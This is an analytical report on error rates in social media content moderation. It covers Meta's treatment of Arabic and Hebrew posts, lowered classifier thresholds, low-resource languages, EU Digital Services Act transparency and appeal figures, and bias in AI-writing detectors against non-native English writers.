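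Some of the unequal treatment came from the rules themselves. Meta banned praise of groups on its list of dangerous organisations, which partly follows US terrorist designations. BSR noted that governments' designations focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. Because Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians were more likely than Israelis to break this rule when they discussed politics. Violations carried heavy penalties. A classifier that applied the rule perfectly would still have removed more of Palestinians' posts.

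Other cases were plain mistakes. A contractor's employee copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, and added #AlAqsa to a block list. Meta then hid the hashtag from its search results, although people were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

Mistakes could also build up for the same user. When Meta wrongly removed a post, it often added a strike to the user's account, and strikes could make later posts harder to find. Meta cancelled the strike if the user appealed successfully, but false strikes remained for users who didn't appeal. One error could therefore reduce the audience for many legitimate posts, and a count of removals wouldn't show that loss.

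BSR found no evidence that Meta or individual employees had set out to harm or benefit either side. It did find several instances of what it called unintentional bias, meaning policies and practices that looked neutral but affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. Interviews and data from the company under review are a weak way to detect deliberate bias. But the finding of unequal effects doesn't depend on intent, and it is harder to dismiss because Meta paid for the review.

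### Judging the deleted posts

For *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) began in May 2021 to collect Arabic posts that users reported Facebook had deleted. Of the 448 posts they gathered, 82% were about the conflict. Ten Arab annotators judged each post against a translated summary of Facebook's rules, without knowing that the posts came from Facebook or had been removed.

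The annotators found no violation in 59.4% of the 4,480 judgements. All ten agreed that 28% of the posts contained no violation and that 10% did. If these judgements are right, the precision of Facebook's removals in this sample was only about 41%, compared with the average of around 91% that Meta reported for Facebook in 2026.

The two figures aren't comparable, mainly because the sample was self-selected. One of the researchers recruited participants through his own Facebook account, which had about 10,000 followers, during a campaign to give the app one-star ratings. Users who thought Facebook had been right to delete a post had little reason to submit it, and 93% of participants called Facebook "highly biased".

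The annotators may also have read the rules differently from Meta. One deleted post was a prayer for Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. The annotators' guidelines prohibited praise of people engaged in terrorist activity but didn't name any, so an annotator could read the post as an ordinary prayer, while Meta could treat it as praise for someone on its list. Whether the removal was an error depends on which reading is used.

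However, the annotators were much more likely to find violations in posts attacking Jews, religious groups or gay people than in posts supporting Palestinians, so they weren't simply defending their own side. The researchers had no non-Arab annotators for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the disagreement with Facebook was specific to Arab users. They published the posts and judgements so that others can check them, whereas nobody outside Meta can check BSR's data.

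Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship from more than 60 countries and acknowledged that the cases weren't necessarily representative. Such collections of complaints can show that a pattern recurs, but not what share of legitimate Palestinian posts Meta removed.

### The lower threshold of October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. Meta usually hid a comment only if its software was at least 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office to Meta's chief executive, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, Meta cut this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories.

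If the scores are accurate probabilities, these thresholds reveal how many harmless comments Meta was willing to hide to catch one more violating comment. Among comments that score exactly *t*, a share *t* break the rules and the rest are harmless, so the ratio of harmless to violating comments at the threshold is:

(1 − *t*) / *t*

This is one harmless comment for every four violating ones at 80%, three for every two at 40%, and three for every one at 25%.

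The total number of false positives depends on how many comments lie between the thresholds. Suppose an operator scores 100,000 comments, with these results:

- 1,000 score at least 80%, and 90% of them break the rules.
- 2,000 score between 40% and 80%, and 60% of them break the rules.
- 3,000 score between 25% and 40%, and 30% of them break the rules.
- 94,000 score below 25%, and 1% of them break the rules.

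| Threshold | Violating comments hidden | Harmless comments hidden | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 900 | 100 | 90% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 2,100 | 900 | 70% | 53% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 50% | 76% | 3.1% |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% hides just over three times as many violating comments and 30 times as many harmless ones. These figures are hypothetical, and Meta's real increase in hidden harmless comments could be larger or smaller. It would probably be larger if the classifier tended to score harmless Palestinian Arabic too high, as BSR's account of its training data suggests it might.

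According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, the 40% threshold worked well in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent content kept coming from the Palestinian areas. A Meta spokesperson said the company needed a lower threshold there to match the results elsewhere, because more of the comments broke the rules.

This reasoning makes sense if the goal is to show readers everywhere about the same amount of abuse, because at a shared threshold, a place with a higher base rate will usually have more violating comments left up. But a higher base rate already leads a classifier to hide more comments at the same threshold. Under the lower threshold, Meta hid a Palestinian's comment with a score of 30% and left up an Israeli's or Egyptian's comment with the same score. That is unequal treatment even if every score was accurate. The arguments for it are that some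 of the hidden comments might have contributed to violence during a war, and that hiding a comment is milder than suspending an account.

The Oversight Board later concluded that lower thresholds for removing content had reduced harmful material but made mistaken removals more likely, according to Today in the Markets' *Meta faces accusations over content moderation in Israel-Hamas conflict*. To limit the damage, Meta withheld the usual strike when its software automatically removed a video for matching a banned one. Meta described the changes as temporary, but a Board decision hosted by the legal database CYRILLA records that Meta had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December 2023. None of these accounts reports how many harmless comments Meta hid.

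### What Meta has changed

Meta accepted many of BSR's 21 recommendations but said its responses weren't an admission that BSR's findings were correct. It made its main changes over several years.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| By September 2022 | A classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew |
| February 2023 | Limits on Facebook accounts' features begin at the seventh strike instead of the second |
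| January 2024 | A narrower ban on "glorification" of listed groups replaces the ban on "praise" |
| November 2024 | Software sends Arabic posts to moderators likely to know the dialect |

Meta (2024) also reported that it had added resources for Hebrew moderation after the October 2023 attack and now allowed more discussion of listed groups in contexts such as elections and peace agreements. These changes address problems that BSR had identified, and the narrower ban should reduce removals that a better classifier could not have prevented.

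In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented and one as in progress, with no further action on the other four. The company counts some partial implementation as "complete", and that label doesn't measure whether errors fell. Meta expects dialect routing to reduce mistakes but gave no error rates from before and after the change.

Meta (2023) marked the recommendation on the Hebrew classifier complete in September 2023. The following month, Schechner and colleagues reported that some of Meta's tools still lacked enough Hebrew data to work effectively. Internal documents quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* showed that Meta had no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew, although the company replied that it had several other ways to check accuracy, including reviews by Hebrew speakers. Without comparable measures for Arabic and Hebrew,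 Meta would struggle to tell whether the gap between them had closed.

The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argued in 2024 that Meta was still removing too much Palestinian content and too little incitement in Hebrew. Meta has since dropped BSR's recommendation to track hate speech by target, such as antisemitic or anti-Arab posts. This tracking would have helped to test part of ARTICLE 19's claim, but Meta decided that broader policy changes took priority.

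### Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua

The Arabic and Hebrew evidence comes from wars, when moderation is especially hard. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, studied four low-resource languages in more ordinary conditions, although its North African research overlapped with the war in Gaza. The project included an online survey of 562 frequent social media users in ten countries, interviews with 69 people (including moderators and company staff), and roundtables with 39 language-technology experts. Elswah and colleagues compared the results.

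| Language | Approximate speakers | Had content removed or restricted | Worried about hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | 100 million | 41% | 77% |
| Kiswahili | 80 million | 22% | 76% |
| Tamil | 80 million | 58% | 82% |
| Quechua | 10 million | 42% | 77% |

The gap between Tamil and Kiswahili is too large to be chance, since the percentages imply between 111 and 161 respondents per language. But local civil society groups circulated the survey, so the respondents may have been unusually political or interested in moderation. The survey measures experiences and beliefs, and its removal figures include posts that broke the rules, so they are not false positive rates. Kiswahili respondents most often blamed their own violations, while about two thirds of the Tamil users whose posts had been restricted thought the platform wanted to silence them.

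The interviews give reasons to expect real errors. Kenyans moderate most Kiswahili content because contractors avoid arranging visas, so Tanzanian posts often go to people who don't know the local context. Quechua moderators had to apply rules translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, including lists of offensive terms that made no sense in Quechua. In its report on Kiswahili, CDT (2024) traced problems in moderating Maghrebi Arabic partly to training data that didn't capture the region's linguistic diversity.

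Some differences in removals between countries come from the rules rather than from errors. TikTok let Kenyans post about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, but told moderators to remove similar videos from Tanzania.

### Wrongful removals and missed abuse together

One person whom CDT interviewed had repeatedly reported harassing messages, but the platform left them up. When the user posted screenshots of the messages to show the harassment, the platform removed the screenshots. Tamil speakers from oppressed castes similarly said that well-known slurs against them stayed online. Platforms removed other Tamil users' posts about politicians, though those users believed the posts broke no rule.

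A classifier that misses a lot of abuse can also flag a lot of harmless posts, because if it can barely distinguish the two, it will make many errors of both kinds at any practical threshold. It might catch 90% of abuse and flag 1% of harmless posts in a language where it works well, but catch 50% and flag 5% in a language where it works poorly.

Moderation in Quechua is largely absent. Some users posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because they expected the platform not to notice. That gave them more freedom to discuss politics, but former moderators said that harmful Quechua posts also stayed up because the offensive terms had no Spanish equivalents in the rules. A platform could report very few wrongful removals in Quechua because it rarely enforced its rules in that language.

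Users' attempts to evade filters make the problem harder. Arabic speakers leave the dots off letters or use a watermelon emoji for Palestine, and Tamil speakers add spaces or asterisks to words. These tricks can stop a bad filter from removing a harmless post, but they can also get abusive posts through, and they produce spellings that rarely appear in training data.

### Replacing moderators with AI

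Companies have begun using large language models to moderate Quechua as well as Spanish. One company's representative told Elswah and colleagues that the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish before reviewing them. Many of the linguists and AI researchers in the study were surprised, because they didn't think the technology was ready for Quechua. The interviews ended in April 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since, so their judgement may be out of date.

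Software could improve on the current system in some ways. A model doesn't get tired or need to decide in 30 seconds to meet a quota. It could also apply different countries' rules without mixing them up, whereas TikTok's moderators admitted they forgot which rules were which. It may be much better than a Kenyan moderator at reviewing Tanzanian posts, even if it is worse than a Tanzanian moderator.

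JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, took the opposite approach, relying mainly on human moderators and assigning them posts from their own countries. CDT found that user satisfaction was high, but the platform has only three million users, and its methods might be too expensive for a company the size of Meta.

CDT didn't test whether replacing moderators raises or lowers error rates. To test this, a platform could have its moderators and a model judge the same random sample of posts in each language, then ask native speakers of the relevant dialects to check both sets of decisions. Platforms often rely instead on machine-translated test sets, which can omit local slurs and how people actually write. A platform that dismissed its dialect-speaking moderators would also lose people who could check the model's decisions and correct its training data.

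## Error rates that platforms publish under the EU Digital Services Act

BSR thought Meta's data on Arabic and Hebrew weren't good enough to publish error rates from. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on how online services deal with illegal and harmful content, now requires the largest platforms to publish such rates for the EU's 24 official languages. Arabic, Turkish and Russian aren't official EU languages, so the requirement doesn't cover some of the languages that minorities in Europe use most.

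### What the Act requires

When a platform removes or restricts a post or an account, it must tell the user, in a statement of reasons, which rule it applied and whether it used automation. Platforms also send these statements to a public database, without personal details or a link to the post, so researchers can count the decisions but can't read the posts to check whether the platform was right.

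Platforms must publish regular reports on their moderation, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to report twice a year, break down the accuracy figures by official language and describe their moderators' language skills. They also face yearly risk assessments and audits.

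Until 2025 each company chose its own format and measure of accuracy. Common templates took effect on 1 July 2025, and the first reports to use them covered the rest of that year. They were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), from Snapchat's owner, Snap, consists of eleven files, including one for automated moderation and one for staff. In the template for automated moderation, companies report accuracy, precision and recall, overall and for each language.

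### The first reports

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of eight large social media platforms with the 630 million statements of reasons they sent to the database for the same six months. The first three columns of figures below come from the platforms. The last column is an estimate of how many of the items those figures cover broke the rules.

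| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1.1% |
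| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

Facebook's figures look contradictory, since its software missed nearly half of all violations and was still 100% accurate. Both can be true after rounding if violations are rare enough, and this makes it possible to work out the base rate. Call the base rate *b*, accuracy *A*, precision *P* and recall *R*. The software misses a share *b*(1 − *R*) of all items. It correctly flags a share *bR*, and makes (1 − *P*)/*P* wrong flags for each correct one. The misses and the wrong flags together make up the share of decisions that are wrong, 1 − *A*, so:

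*b* = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*]

On this estimate, Facebook tested its software on something like ordinary posts, while nearly everything in TikTok's sample broke the rules. A program that flagged every item would have had a precision of about 96% on TikTok's sample and 1% at most on Facebook's. TikTok's precision of 97.6% is therefore much less impressive than Facebook's 96%.

The estimate assumes that a platform's accuracy, precision and recall describe the same items and follow the standard definitions. Snapchat's figures can't meet both conditions, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% imply an accuracy of at least about 90%, and Snapchat reported 84%. It may have averaged results from different countries or types of content.

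TikTok seems to have used its own definition of recall. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* describes the same 93.8% as the share of violating content that automated systems dealt with before any human review. If "violating content" here means only the content TikTok found, the figure excludes everything TikTok missed. Suppose users post 1,000 violating videos. Software removes 563, moderators remove 37 and nobody notices the other 400. The software dealt with 93.8% of the videos that TikTok found, but its true recall is 56.3%.

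YouTube's recall of 0.15% is hard to believe for the opposite reason. YouTube reported that it acted on its own initiative about 30 million times against user content that broke its terms. If software took all of those actions with the reported precision and recall, people in the EU must have posted about 17 billion violating items in six months, or 36 for every monthly user YouTube claims. YouTube more likely measured something else. Its reported accuracy of 98.9% doesn't show that the software works either, because the figures imply that only about 1.1% of items broke the rules, and software that flagged nothing would have been about as accurate.

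A platform that searches thoroughly for violations it missed will report a lower recall than one that counts only the violations it found. Facebook's 52% may therefore reflect a stricter test than TikTok's 93.8%, and a regulator who ranked platforms by these figures could reward less careful measurement.

### Missing languages and mismatched counts

Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven. Pinterest gave no breakdown, perhaps because most of its content is images. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of posts, but country is a poor substitute because a figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German. Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves on LinkedIn. They write in one passage that it gave figures for 22 languages, but in another they criticize it for reporting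 by country. The first version fits their count of four platforms that reported by language.

The database can't fill these gaps, because its counts often differ from those in the reports. The two sources should match for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms.

| Platform | Actions in its report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.81 million | 183.87 million |
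| TikTok | 258.69 million | 169.18 million |
| YouTube, user content | 29.95 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.87 million | None |

Facebook and Instagram also described extensive automated moderation in their reports but didn't mark any statement in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, although it said it had usually acted on the day the content was created. Anyone who used the database to study automated mistakes would miss most of the automated decisions on these platforms.

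### How many of Facebook's actions were wrong

If Facebook's 96% precision held for all 171.81 million of its own-initiative actions, about 6.9 million of them were mistakes, or roughly one for every 38 of its monthly users in the EU.

This isn't an estimate of Facebook's real mistakes, though, because the 96% describes automated moderation and people made some of the decisions. Rounding alone means the result could be anywhere from 6.0 to 7.7 million. Meta has also published a lower precision figure for Facebook worldwide, "more than 90%" for the third quarter of 2025, which is half of the period that the EU report covers. At the 91% it gave for mid-2026, the same calculation gives 15.5 million mistakes. The worldwide figure covers removals by people as well as software, which may explain some of the difference.

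A bigger problem is that the actions are so varied. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) counts 108.7 million account closures in the EU in the first half of 2025, compared with 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts and comments. Meta listed 98% of the closures under "account integrity", which presumably covers mostly fake accounts. Software may judge nearly all of those accounts correctly but still get a large share of hate speech wrong. Outsiders can't separate the two because Facebook put 70% of its decisions in the second half of 2025 in an unspecified "other" category, according to *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati.

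### Overturn rates in large and small languages

Before the common template, Meta's only indicator of accuracy was the automation overturn rate, the share of items removed by software that Meta later restored. For January to June 2025, the rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, but it was higher in each of the 24 languages on both apps. The language figures cover only ordinary content, so the overall figure presumably also includes closed accounts and other items that Meta rarely restores.

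The table combines the Facebook rates with the Instagram rates from Meta (2025) and adds the number of reviewers, whom the two apps share.

| Language | Overturned on Facebook | Overturned on Instagram | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.7% | 6.7% | 310 |
| French | 15.7% | 9.4% | 606 |
| German | 18.5% | 7.1% | 635 |
| Italian | 23.1% | 6.6% | 343 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 6.1% | 3,045 |
| Polish | 9.7% | 10.7% | 135 |
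| Dutch | 20.3% | 21.3% | 111 |
| Danish | 16.2% | 22.1% | 23 |
| Croatian | 6.8% | 9.9% | 56 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 16.8% | 3 |
| Latvian | 10.2% | 13.4% | 3 |
| Maltese | 24.7% | 9.1% | 1 |
| Irish | 6.3% | 9.9% | 0 |

Smaller languages seem to have higher error rates than larger ones on Instagram, but lower rates on Facebook. On Instagram, the simple average is 7.2% for English, French, German, Italian and Spanish and 13.3% for the other 19 languages. On Facebook, the averages are 17.7% and 11.4%. The Instagram gap is what one would expect if software makes more mistakes where it has less training data, but the Facebook gap is not. Spanish has the lowest rate of all on Instagram and the third highest on Facebook.

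The two apps share most of their moderation staff and systems, so it is hard to see why Spanish would be harder to moderate on one than on the other. People may post different things on each app, or complain about removals more readily on one. Some rates may also be based on very few removals. Meta doesn't publish the number for each language, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Maltese Facebook users really had the worst results or whether the 24.7% came from a few dozen posts.

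A high overturn rate can mean either that the software made many mistakes or that Meta was good at correcting them. Meta calls the rate only "directionally approximate", because it restores some posts that broke the rules and never restores some that didn't. Facebook's low rate for Irish could reflect poor correction rather than few mistakes. Meta had no Irish-language reviewers, so some people whose Irish posts it wrongly removed may have appealed to someone who couldn't read them.

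### Moderators per language

Raw reviewer counts make the gap in attention between large and small languages look bigger than it is. Meta's Spanish and Portuguese teams also cover posts from outside the EU. About 4,600 other reviewers worldwide handle content such as nudity, for which language matters less. A language with fewer users also needs fewer reviewers.

The languages rank differently by number of reviewers per monthly Facebook user in the countries where each is the main language. Croatian has about 24 reviewers per million users, more than German's 17. Polish has between five and six, although Poland has 24.5 million users, and Latvian has fewer than three. Meta's staffing is therefore uneven, but small languages don't always have fewer reviewers per user.

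These ratios don't capture the problems of very small teams. A lone Maltese-language reviewer can't work day and night, and nobody else on the team can give a second opinion on an appeal. If that reviewer misunderstands a phrase, the mistake can affect every Maltese post that needs human review.

None of the eight platforms had moderators for all 24 languages in the second half of 2025. The Danish centre's shorter report, *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026), found that all eight had moderators for German, French, Spanish and English, but only about five had any for Danish, Swedish, the Baltic languages and most eastern European ones. TikTok cut its Danish-speaking moderators from 27 to 11 between 2023 and 2025, while Snapchat increased its number from 15 to 56.

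These figures show where a platform has the staff to catch its software's mistakes, but they don't measure how many mistakes there are. A platform with excellent software would need fewer moderators. Even a platform with plenty of moderators might give them only 30 seconds to review each post.

### Why appeals can't reveal precision

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy argues that counts of removals and appeals can't show how accurate a platform is. Davy gives an example from late 2024, when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was wrongly removing more posts, but it doesn't show how many, because many people never appeal and some groups appeal more readily than others.

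Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages, and 100 of the removals in the first language and 200 in the second are mistakes. Half of the users affected by these mistakes appeal in the first language, but only a tenth do in the second, perhaps because the appeal form is badly translated. If all these appeals succeed, the platform restores 50 posts in the first language and 20 in the second, or 5% and 2% of removals. Judged by these overturn rates, the second language appears to have less than half the error rate of the first, although its actual error rate is twice as high.

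Meta's own figures for Facebook show how much appeals can vary. The table covers ordinary content in the EU in the first half of 2025.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Complaints per 100 removals | Complaints that succeeded | Restored per 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 23.0 | 17% | 4.0 |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21.4 | 12% | 2.5 |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 13.7 | 55% | 7.6 |
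| Spam | 10,943,611 | 3.6 | 27% | 1.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 2.6 | 94% | 2.5 |

Meta restored the same share of removals for hateful conduct and for cybersecurity, but for very different reasons. Many people complained about hateful-conduct removals and few of them won, while hardly anyone complained about cybersecurity removals and nearly everyone who did won. If the people who complained were typical, 12% of the first kind of removal and 94% of the second would have been mistakes. More plausibly, those who posted malicious links knew better than to appeal, and most of the complaints came from people with a good case. But the same numbers could also arise if thousands of people had lost harmless links and never bothered to complain. (Some complaints concern posts that Meta removed in an earlier period, so the ratios are approximate.)

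Closed accounts raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Facebook received only about 3.5 complaints for every 100 accounts it closed, and 23% of those complaints succeeded. Someone who runs 10,000 fake accounts has little reason to appeal each closure. In those six months, Meta also restored 4.6 million Instagram accounts in the EU after complaints. Even if Meta was generous in restoring some of them, many people temporarily lost access to their accounts when they probably shouldn't have.

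Davy proposes that platforms sample their decisions and have people judge whether each one followed the rules. Outside experts recommended this to Facebook in 2019, and warned that reversals on appeal shouldn't be "the sole public metric of accuracy". Facebook objected that ambiguous cases would complicate the results. The disagreement over the prayer for Ahmed Yassin showed that ambiguity is a real problem, but a platform could report how often its reviewers disagreed. Facebook was already using such measures internally.

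He blames the law's weakness on how the EU drafted it. In its 2020 consultation, the Commission asked companies which figures they already published, and the final list closely resembled their answers. Meta has published worldwide estimates of its precision since December 2025, so he is too pessimistic when he writes that it releases none. The new template also requires platforms to report precision for automated moderation. His description of the Act's accuracy indicators as "essentially meaningless" still fits several platforms, because they seem to have measured them so differently.

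### Decisions by an outside appeals body

The Act also lets users take a dispute to an independent body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report*. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default.

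| Type of dispute | Reviewed | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Platform left content up | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| All | About 2,900 | 59% | 7,378 |

The 59% covers only reviewed disputes, so it does not measure the share of all moderation decisions that are wrong. About three quarters of the reviewed cases concerned content that a platform had left up, so the figure reflects missed violations more than wrongful removals. It would fall if more people disputed suspensions, even if the platforms' decisions stayed the same.

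The 52% covers only removals that somebody chose to dispute. These users had to learn that the centre existed, fill in a form in one of seven languages and have a case within its remit, which excludes copyright and impersonation. People who thought the platform was right had little reason to do this, which would raise the rate. But platforms may already have restored the most obvious mistakes after internal complaints, which would lower it. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The centre reviewed 341 removals from Facebook in a year, while Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary items in the EU in six months.

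The 63% for content left up depends even more on who submitted the cases. Over 1,000 of the reviewed cases came from three civil society groups, which were often trying to document a pattern of hate speech. In cases submitted by digiQ, a Slovak group, the centre overturned 84% of the platforms' decisions. This is good evidence that platforms left up many hateful posts in Slovak after someone had reported them. The 84% doesn't measure the share of Slovak hate speech that platforms miss, because digiQ chose which posts to submit.

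The 7,378 default decisions contain no finding about the content. Counting them as errors would raise the share of decisions in users' favour from 59% to 88%, but leaving them out may also mislead, because the platforms determine which cases the centre can review. Across all the removal disputes that the centre decided, the platforms' error rate could be anywhere from about 17%, if they were right in every default case, to about 84%, if they were wrong in every one. This range applies only to people who brought an eligible dispute.

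Suspended users fare worst. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre says platforms sometimes claim that they can't find the content, or send only the user's profile text. A user wrongly banned by software can therefore win by default without anyone examining the ban, and the platform can still refuse to restore the account. Across all dispute bodies, Meta received 491 decisions about Facebook in the first half of 2025, of which 295 went against it. It reported implementing the decisions in 32% of disputes.

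## AI-writing detectors and non-native English writers

An essay carries no record of who wrote it, so many universities use AI-writing detectors, programs that judge from the wording whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A widely quoted 2023 study found that these programs flagged as AI-written most of a set of essays by non-native English speakers. The best current detectors seem to make far fewer mistakes on unaided writing, but they still flag a lot of human writing that AI has polished, and people working in a second language have more reason to want that help.

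### How detectors judge a text

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next token, so its text tends to be predictable. Some detectors use this in reverse. They run a language model over a finished text and record the probability it gives to each token, based on the tokens before it. For a text of *N* tokens, the average surprise is called the entropy:

*H* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens)

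Perplexity, a more common measure, is *e* to the power of *H*. A perplexity of 12 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 12 equally likely tokens. The detector flags texts with low perplexity.

Plain vocabulary lowers the score. Suppose the model assigns "traffic" a probability of 10% and "gridlock" 0.2% as the next word after "The city has serious problems with". "Traffic" adds 2.3 to the sum, while "gridlock" adds 6.2. A writer who knows only "traffic" will therefore produce more predictable text, which looks more machine-written.

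Grammatical mistakes have the opposite effect, because the model assigns them low probability. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech had higher entropy on average (3.48) than essays by native-speaking schoolchildren (3.19). They think grammatical errors affect entropy more than limited vocabulary does in Czech because its word forms are so complex. Entropy was only 2.97 among the most proficient learners. A student who has mastered the grammar but still has a modest vocabulary may therefore be more likely than a beginner to be wrongly flagged by this method.

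According to Hao's *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), the most common approach is to train a classifier on texts labelled as human or machine, much as developers train toxicity classifiers. Some of these classifiers use perplexity as one of several features, and others learn their features from the raw text. Both kinds can make mistakes on writing unlike their training examples. Al Ali and colleagues trained a simple Czech detector mainly on news and magazine articles. It wrongly flagged 8.7% of non-native essays and 6.2% of native ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also wrongly flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT's release.

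### The 2023 study

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven widely used detectors on 88 essays by American eighth graders (usually aged 13 or 14) and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. They then had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them. The table shows the average share of essays that the detectors flagged as AI-written.

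| Essays | Original wording | After ChatGPT changed the wording |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL, made richer | 61.2% | 11.8% |
| American, made simpler | 5.2% | 56.7% |

The swap is good evidence that the detectors were reacting to word choice. It also had the absurd implication that students could avoid a false accusation of using AI by using AI.

At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, all seven would have flagged at most three of the same essays. A teacher who checks a flag with a second detector may therefore repeat the first one's mistake.

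The study has several weaknesses. The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language, since one came from people preparing for an exam and the other from schoolchildren answering different questions. Liang and colleagues described the work as a pilot with small samples, and noted that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Turnitin, a company that sells a detector to universities, objected that all the TOEFL essays were under 150 words and that the study hadn't included its product. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy, according to *AI for scientific integrity*.

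Al Ali and colleagues also found a gap in predictability when they measured the same essays with Llama 3.2, a newer model than GPT-2. The average entropy was 2.50 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones, which correspond to perplexities of about 12 and 20. If the scores follow a bell curve with the spread they reported, a detector that treated scores below 2.3 as AI-written would flag about 30% of the TOEFL essays and 6% of the American ones. A newer model alone wouldn't have fixed a detector that relied only on predictability.

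### A detector built for one exam

The main contrary result comes from ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. In *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment* (2024), Jiang, Hao, Fauss and Li trained their own detectors for GRE essays. Jiang puts the detectors' accuracy at close to 100%. In a summary of the study, Hao writes that carefully developed detectors don't necessarily disadvantage non-native speakers, and that Liang and colleagues' small dataset led people to overreact.

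ETS has a stake in this conclusion, but its researchers could make a much fairer comparison. Everyone who takes the GRE writes under the same conditions, and the test provides many genuine essays by native and non-native speakers. A detector trained on many learners' essays labelled as human is less likely to misclassify plain English as machine-written.

The result may not hold for the products that universities buy, which have to handle any topic, length and kind of assignment. Specialised detectors also need regular retraining. Hao later found that detectors trained on essays from older OpenAI models were generally poor at recognising essays by GPT-5.

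Together, the two studies suggest that some early detectors had this bias, but that detecting AI writing doesn't inevitably produce it.

### Tests of current products

The best recent evidence on commercial detectors comes from Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays. Three of the six admissions cycles came before ChatGPT was widely available, so they could treat any flag on those essays as a false positive. The table gives the range over those three cycles for two products, GPTZero and Pangram. Both label texts "mixed" when they seem partly human and partly AI.

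| Detector | Labels counted as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one wrong flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero 3.9 | "AI", high confidence only | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.5% to 1.4% |
| GPTZero 3.9 | "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0% to 1.6% | 4.7% to 6.8% |
| Pangram 3.1 | "AI" | 0.0% to 0.1% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Pangram 3.1 | "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% to 2.8% | 6.3% to 11.9% |

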